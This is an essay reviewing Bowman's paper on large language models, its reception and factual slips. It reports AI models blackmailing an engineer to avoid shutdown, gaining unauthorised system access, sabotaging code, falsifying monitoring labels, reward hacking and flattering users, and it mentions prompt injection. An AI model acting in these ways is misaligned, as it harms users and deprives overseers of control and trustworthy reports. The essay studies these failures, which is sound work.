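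Bowman illustrates the second trend with two faults. Sycophancy is answering subjective questions in a way that flatters the user's stated beliefs. Bowman uses "sandbagging" to mean endorsing common misconceptions more often when the user seems less educated. Most writers now use the word to mean deliberately performing below one's ability, for example on a test of dangerous skills, so a newcomer may well misread this passage. The older sense matters for his argument about made-up facts. A developer might train a model to be truthful by having people check its statements. If the model can predict which ones they will check, it may learn to be truthful only about those, and will then look more trustworthy than it is.

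Sycophancy became front-page news in April 2025, when an update to ChatGPT made it flatter users extravagantly and encourage impulsive decisions. Goodfire's *On Optimism for Interpretability* notes that OpenAI had tested the update but learned of the problem only from users' reports. Goodfire has an interest in the story because it sells interpretability tools, but the episode closely resembles a 2023 case that Bowman mentions, in which Microsoft's Bing Chat behaved manipulatively after extensive testing.

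### Writing the values down

Claim 7 relies on developers being able to give a model roughly the values they choose. When they train on human feedback, those values are spread over many small judgements, and nobody states them in full. Constitutional AI makes the values explicit, so outsiders can read what the developers were aiming for. It also leaves much of the judging to a model, which saves labour.

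Bowman also reports that, counterintuitively, showing a model more examples of unwanted behaviour during pretraining can make it easier to train that behaviour away afterwards. A model's values therefore aren't an average of the text it was trained on.

A model's values can also differ from its developer's written principles. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* has grown from a list of rules into a long description of the character the company wants. Anthropic writes in it that the document directly shapes Claude's behaviour, but that this behaviour "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". So Anthropic can influence Claude's behaviour but can't guarantee that it will match the document, as claims 4 and 7 together imply. The constitution also sets out Anthropic's own intentions. Claim 7 is right that a model *need not* express its makers' values, but a company that can choose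 a model's values will usually choose ones it likes.

The best recent evidence on both claims comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026), which Bowman co-authored. The paper starts from the finding that, in fictional scenarios, Claude 4 models sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers think the main cause was a gap in safety training, which had consisted almost entirely of conversations. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it fell back on what it had learned in pretraining about how AIs in such stories behave. It behaved even worse when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude.

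The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar scenarios in which the AI behaved well. This reduced misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. When the example answers also reasoned about ethics, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%. They then got the same improvement from a dataset one twenty-eighth the size, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma, rather than an AI being tempted, and Claude gives careful advice. The quality of that advice was crucial. When the researchers left out the step in which Claude rewrote its answers to fit the constitution, misbehaviour went back up to 19%. In a separate experiment, documents about the constitution and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

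This strongly supports claim 7, because written principles changed what the models did in situations that the principles never mention. It also shows that steering can appear to work in tests but fail elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had trained directly on scenarios like those in the test and hardly ever blackmailed anyone, but in unfamiliar situations it misbehaved far more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had the newer training. Kutasov and colleagues say that even Opus 4.5's score of 0% doesn't guarantee safety, and that their audits can't rule out catastrophic actions. Lindsey, writing seven months later, is more pessimistic, saying that alignment training "often generalizes poorly". Both accounts can be true if good generalisation is possible but takes unusually well-chosen data, and developers can't be sure beforehand which data those are.

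### From chatbots to agents

Bowman forecast in 2023 that companies would deploy LLMs as agents, starting in fields such as software engineering where results are easy to measure. He expected this to make steering harder, because an agent's own actions keep putting it in situations that its developers didn't foresee. Many of an agent's errors would only make it useless, but the dangerous ones would leave it able to pursue the wrong goal effectively.

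Agents have since arrived, along with some of the predicted trouble. In July 2026, Anthropic published case studies in which models from several developers sabotaged code, assisted fraud and falsified labels meant for monitoring other AI systems. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes worse cases, in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during security tests. The testers had deliberately switched off the safeguards against hacking, and in three of the incidents a configuration mistake had left the models connected to the internet. Anthropic partly blames its own operational security, but also the models' motivated reasoning and their willingness to do harm to complete a narrow task. These cases differ a little from what Bowman feared, because the models were pursuing the task they had been given, though by means that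 nobody had authorised.

Specialists disagree about how much such failures matter for the future. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (evhub, 2025), Evan Hubinger of Anthropic says that most current models are pretty well aligned but that he is still very worried about later ones. In a later essay, Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* (2025), Bowman says he thinks existing methods can probably align early human-level systems well enough, but that researchers are unlikely to understand alignment in time to predict whether a particular attempt will succeed. He would therefore rely on many separate ways of catching a misaligned model and retraining it. He gives Claude 3.7 as a limited early example. Tests of partly trained versions found signs of reward hacking, which means scoring well on a task without properly doing it, and changes to the fine-tuning only partly fixed this. He admits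 that his approach largely gives up on principled, highly confident arguments for safety. If he is right, developers cannot yet meet a regulator's demand for advance proof that a powerful model is safe.

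## How readers used the paper, and where it falls short

### What reviewers took from it

Willison (2023), a programmer who blogs about LLMs, called the paper "succinct, readable and dense with valuable information" three days after Bowman posted it. Five days later, The Next Platform recommended it to "damned near everyone".

The most substantial review, by James Grimmelmann, appeared on Jotwell in June 2023. Writing for fellow legal scholars, he called the paper an "ideal field guide" and "table stakes" for legal debates about LLMs, meaning the least a participant should know. He also applied its claims to law. Courts often have to decide what was in someone's mind, such as whether they knew a statement was fraudulent or subconsciously copied another person's work. If nobody can trace how an LLM arrived at its output, as claim 5 implies, it is hard to see how a court would answer such questions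 about text an LLM wrote. Grimmelmann thinks claim 3 raises a related problem, because lawyers will have to decide when to treat ChatGPT as a mere algorithm, "like throwing darts at a dictionary", and when to speak of it as acting with malice.

He supplied examples that Bowman doesn't have. One is prompt injection, in which a malicious user writes text that overrides the developer's instructions to the model. Another is that GPT-4 could solve coding competition problems that were online before its training data ended, but not problems posted even a week later. This illustrates claim 8 well, because competition problems don't become much harder in a week, so memorization is the most likely explanation for the difference.

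Yet Grimmelmann also describes LLMs as "syntactic engines (or stochastic parrots)", and says that all they do is predict which words follow which. Bowman wrote claim 3 partly to correct this view. Grimmelmann is right that pretraining teaches a network to predict words, but that doesn't determine how the network does it. The Othello network also only predicts the next move, and it does so by keeping track of the board. Under claim 3, Grimmelmann lists surprising things that LLMs can do "even though they are only syntactic engines", but much of Bowman's evidence is about what researchers found inside the models. Someone who learned about the paper from this review could accept the heading of claim 3 and still believe that LLMs are only syntactic engines.

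Grimmelmann also stretches claim 6, taking it to mean that there is "no necessary limit to this progress", which might continue indefinitely. Bowman says only that human performance is not the limit, and there could be others. He even reports a 2022 survey in which 51% of language-technology researchers thought that some important problems would require structure designed by experts, such as a built-in grammar or symbolic reasoning. If they were right, LLMs of the present kind would eventually fall short. But he mentions the survey under claim 2, where a reader thinking about claim 6 is unlikely to look for it.

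*Eight Things to Know about LLMS*, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, reprints the list and adds an argument. People can worry that an alien superintelligence will destroy the world, or that everyone will start using AI before anyone properly understands its abilities and failures. The second worry does not depend on "foom", slang for an AI rapidly making itself much more intelligent. It needs only the premise that "AI capability is increasing faster than our AI understanding".

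Readers can reasonably conclude from claims 1 and 5 that the gap between what LLMs can do and how well researchers understand them is widening, though Bowman's evidence doesn't quite establish it. Claim 1 describes a trend in capability, but claim 5 describes only the state of interpretability in early 2023, not how fast it was improving. Bowman comes closest in his discussion, where he expects existing techniques for controlling LLMs to break down further as models become more capable. The argument is stronger now because capability has risen greatly since 2023, while two leading interpretability teams have given up complete understanding as their main aim.

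### Little evidence of use in policy or teaching

Bowman wrote for policymakers, but that doesn't prove that they read the paper. DAIR.AI, an education site, says on its page about the paper that it is "frequently cited in onboarding materials and policy discussions". The page gives no examples, so this is weak evidence.

Better evidence might resemble the citation record of one of Bowman's sources. AI Impacts lists ten places where writers cited its *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022), including Bloomberg, *The Economist*, Politico and five pieces in *The New York Times*. Anyone can check how those writers used the figures. DAIR.AI offers nothing comparable for the eight claims. Good evidence of influence on policy would be a hearing or government report in which somebody relied on a particular claim, preferably one where the claim changed a decision. A syllabus would be enough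 to show use in teaching. The reviews do show that the paper reached legal scholars, programmers and people who work with high-performance computers, who probably knew more about the technology than the average legislator did.

In the one well-documented case of someone studying the paper closely, Matuschak wrote questions and answers about it in his public note *Bowman, S. R. (2023). Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models*. He calls claim 2 "perhaps the most alarming". He asks for an ability of GPT-3 that became apparent only after its release, the two reasons why LLMs can outperform people, and Bowman's argument that developers have limited awareness of what a new model can do. None of these answers is in the paper's headings. A teacher could similarly give students the eight claims and ask what supports each one.

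### Where a newcomer is likely to stumble

Swizec's blog summary, *Eight things to know about LLMs*, calls the paper "very accessible" but gets several things in it wrong. He writes that GPT-3 took 20,000 times as much computation to train as GPT-2. Bowman's figure compares GPT-3 with the original GPT, two generations earlier. The mistake is easy to make because Bowman describes all three models in one paragraph and gives a single ratio at the end, but it makes the increase in computation over one generation look as large as the increase over two.

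Swizec also writes that in late 2022 LLMs reached a level that experts had not expected until 2026 or 2027. In the forecasting contest Bowman describes, the first year's results beat the forecast for 2024, and GPT-4 later beat the forecast for 2025 on the only task with a reported score. Swizec overstates the forecasters' error by a year or two and treats forecasts about two tests as a forecast about general capability.

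Bowman's most instructive mistake is about claim 4. He explains the difficulty of steering models partly by saying that the same prompt rarely produces the same result twice. This is true of many chatbots because the software usually picks each token at random, favouring more likely ones. A developer can remove most of this variation by always choosing the most likely token, but the steering problem would remain. A model that flatters its users could give the same flattering answer every time and still not behave as its developer wanted. Bowman never distinguishes the difficulty of steering from randomness, and people who have only briefly used a chatbot will naturally think of randomness first.

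Bowman's first page of argument is also harder than his headings suggest. He says that the size of a model is "measured in parameters" and computation "measured in FLOPs", without explaining either term. (FLOPs are arithmetic operations on numbers with decimal points.) He then shows a graph from OpenAI whose vertical axis is in bits per word. This is the pretraining loss again, on a scale where one bit means a choice between two equally likely words and two bits a choice among four. Bowman explains pretraining loss quite well, by comparing the task to autocomplete, but only in a footnote to the following section, so a newcomer has to interpret the graph before learning what it measures.

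One of the paper's figures could mislead a reader who skims. It shows GPT-4's drawings of a unicorn improving over the course of training, though this version of the model had no visual training. Under claim 3, Bowman presents the drawings as a popular demonstration that LLMs can handle visual information, and warns that they may be cherry-picked. Under claim 8, he uses the same unicorn as an example of a success that proves little. He is candid about the weak evidence, but a reader who looks at the pictures and skips claim 8 will probably remember the unicorn as proof that LLMs can handle visual information.

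### The extinction figure and other slips

Bowman's most serious factual error is his claim that most of the 738 researchers who answered a survey gave a "greater than 10% chance" to human extinction caused by people's inability to control AI.

AI Impacts, which ran the survey, received 738 responses, some of them partial, but it put this question to only some of the participants. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which reports the survey's next round, also reports that 162 people answered the question in the earlier round, with a median of 10% and a mean of 20.5%. Because the median was 10%, at least half of them answered 10% or less, so a majority cannot have answered more than 10%. Bowman could correctly have written that at least half of the 162 gave a chance of 10% *or more*.

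Bowman also shortened the survey question. AI Impacts asked about "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species", but his quotation stops after "extinction". The survey's figure could therefore reflect answers from people who think it quite likely that humans will permanently lose control of their future to machines, but very unlikely that they will all die.

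Although few people answered the question, a random 162 of the respondents can represent the rest fairly well, with a margin of error of about eight percentage points on a result near 50%. AI Impacts' *FAQ*, written mainly about the 2023 round, explains that the organisers give many questions to a random subset of respondents so that they can ask more questions overall. In 2023, 661 people answered the same question and the median was again 10%.

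The choice of question matters more. In 2022, AI Impacts also asked 149 participants how likely future AI advances in general were to cause human extinction or disempowerment, and their median answer was 5%. Losing control of AI is only one way this could happen, so if the answers formed a single consistent set of beliefs, the median for the general question would be at least as high as the one for loss of control. The organisers suggest that the difference could be noise, or that people find a specific story more probable than a vague one. Bowman reports only the question with the higher median. The disagreement among researchers is also striking. Of those who answered a broader question about the long-run effects of advanced AI, 25% gave an "extremely bad" result no chance at all.

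These errors don't overturn Bowman's point that concern about losing control of AI is "fairly broadly shared" among researchers, since a median of 10% is enough to support it. But policymakers are more likely to remember the number than the point, and The Next Platform reported the number less accurately still. It told its readers that survey data suggest a greater than 10% chance of extinction from loss of control, which presents opinion as something close to a measured risk. The survey's organisers warn against reading such numbers as reliable forecasts. They cite another study in which college graduates' estimates of existential risk from AI differed by a factor of nearly a million, depending on how the researchers asked.

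This slip is easy to make, and *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* makes it too. Its text reports that up to 51.4% of respondents gave a "greater than 10% chance", but its chart counts everyone who answered 10% or higher. The chart must be right, because none of the medians was above 10%.

Bowman's footnote on reading contains a simpler mistake. He writes that LLMs see over 10,000 times as much text as people do, but gives the figures as over one trillion words for an LLM and "tens of thousands" for a human adolescent. Those figures would put the ratio in the tens of millions, and a typical teenager would have seen fewer words than many novels contain. He probably meant "tens of millions" of words, which fits his ratio. The argument of claim 6 is unaffected, since LLMs see vastly more text either way, but a newcomer who repeats the footnote's word counts will exaggerate the difference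 about a thousandfold. Bowman also misdates the extinction survey in his citation, giving 2020 although AI Impacts ran it in the summer of 2022.

### A view from the laboratories

Rogers and Luccioni dispute several claims like Bowman's but do not cite his paper, so their article is not a reply to it. Some criticisms do apply directly to what he wrote, and the first concerns his standpoint.

Bowman says the eight claims are "reasonably widely shared" among the researchers who develop LLMs, and that these researchers are "largely based in private labs". He was working at such a lab himself. A newcomer might therefore ask whether the paper surveys what is known or what one industry believes. Companies have reasons to want outsiders to think that spending reliably produces better models. They may also benefit if outsiders believe developers have little influence over what their models can do,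 since people tend to blame others less for what they couldn't control.

Bowman can fairly reply that he disclosed his position and gave references for readers to check. It is also unflattering for a company to admit that it can't reliably steer its products or explain how they work. He says people outside the technical community should lead in deciding what to do about LLMs.

Some of the views are common outside the labs, too. In the 2023 survey, which covered authors at six AI publication venues, only 20% of the 912 people asked thought it more likely than not that users in 2028 would be able to know the true reasons for an AI system's choices. This agrees well with claim 5. But the same survey suggests that researchers are not uniformly worried, because about 55% of those asked attributed people's concerns about future AI risks largely or almost entirely to misunderstandings of AI research.

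The harder problem is that outsiders can't check all of the evidence. Bowman supports claim 1 with OpenAI's account of how accurately it forecast GPT-4's performance, at a time when companies had mostly stopped publishing how they trained their newest models. He acknowledges in his discussion that this secrecy hinders science. It also means that readers of his survey can read OpenAI's report but can't repeat the work.

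### What the headings leave behind

The eight full-sentence headings made the paper easy to share. Marginal Revolution, The Next Platform and Matuschak all reprint them as a list. But none of the six recommendations and summaries described above repeats Bowman's caution that LLMs represented the world only weakly and sporadically. Nor do any of them mention what may be his best advice to officials, to make important decisions about LLMs "in ways that are resilient to mistaken assumptions". He put it at the end of the last part of his discussion, where few people who came for the list would have found it.

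It would be unfair to blame Bowman for everything that others left out, but he could have put more of the caveats into his full-sentence headings. A shorter heading such as "Scaling" would have been safer, but it would have been no use to a busy reader. The words "not yet" in claim 5 show that the situation may change, whereas claim 4 is a flat, undated statement that there are no reliable techniques for steering LLMs.

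Bowman also writes little about the people and resources behind an LLM. He mentions human annotators as a source of feedback that shapes a model's values and as workers whose checks a model might learn to predict, but he doesn't discuss who they are or how companies treat them. He says LLMs learn from more than a trillion words, but not who wrote those words or whether the writers agreed to this use, even though copyright was among the first questions legal scholars asked. He mentions access and the concentration of power only in one list.

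Bowman would presumably answer that he chose eight surprising technical facts and left most value judgements to others. That is a good reason for a short paper to leave out annotators' pay, but a weaker one for leaving out power, because his own claims bear on it. If capability follows investment, the organisations that can afford the largest investments will have the most capable models. If developers can give a model values "more or less of their choosing", it matters a great deal who chooses them. Bowman suggests that outside bodies could write constitutions for AI models, but he doesn't ask who would appoint these bodies or what would make a company obey them. A policymaker would need to ask both questions before acting on the idea.

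### Which introduction for which reader

Bowman tells newcomers what is strange about LLMs but explains rather little about how they work. Sofia Serrano, Zander Brumbaugh and Noah Smith explain more in *Language Models: A Guide for the Perplexed* (2023), so a student or an official who will work on AI for months should probably begin there. *Six misconceptions about large language models*, from August 2026, gives diagnostic questions, which are more useful for assessing a particular claim about an LLM. Bowman's paper suits a reader who roughly knows what an LLM is and has an hour to find out which of their assumptions are wrong. That reader would do better to take the extinction figure from AI Impacts than from Bowman's paper.
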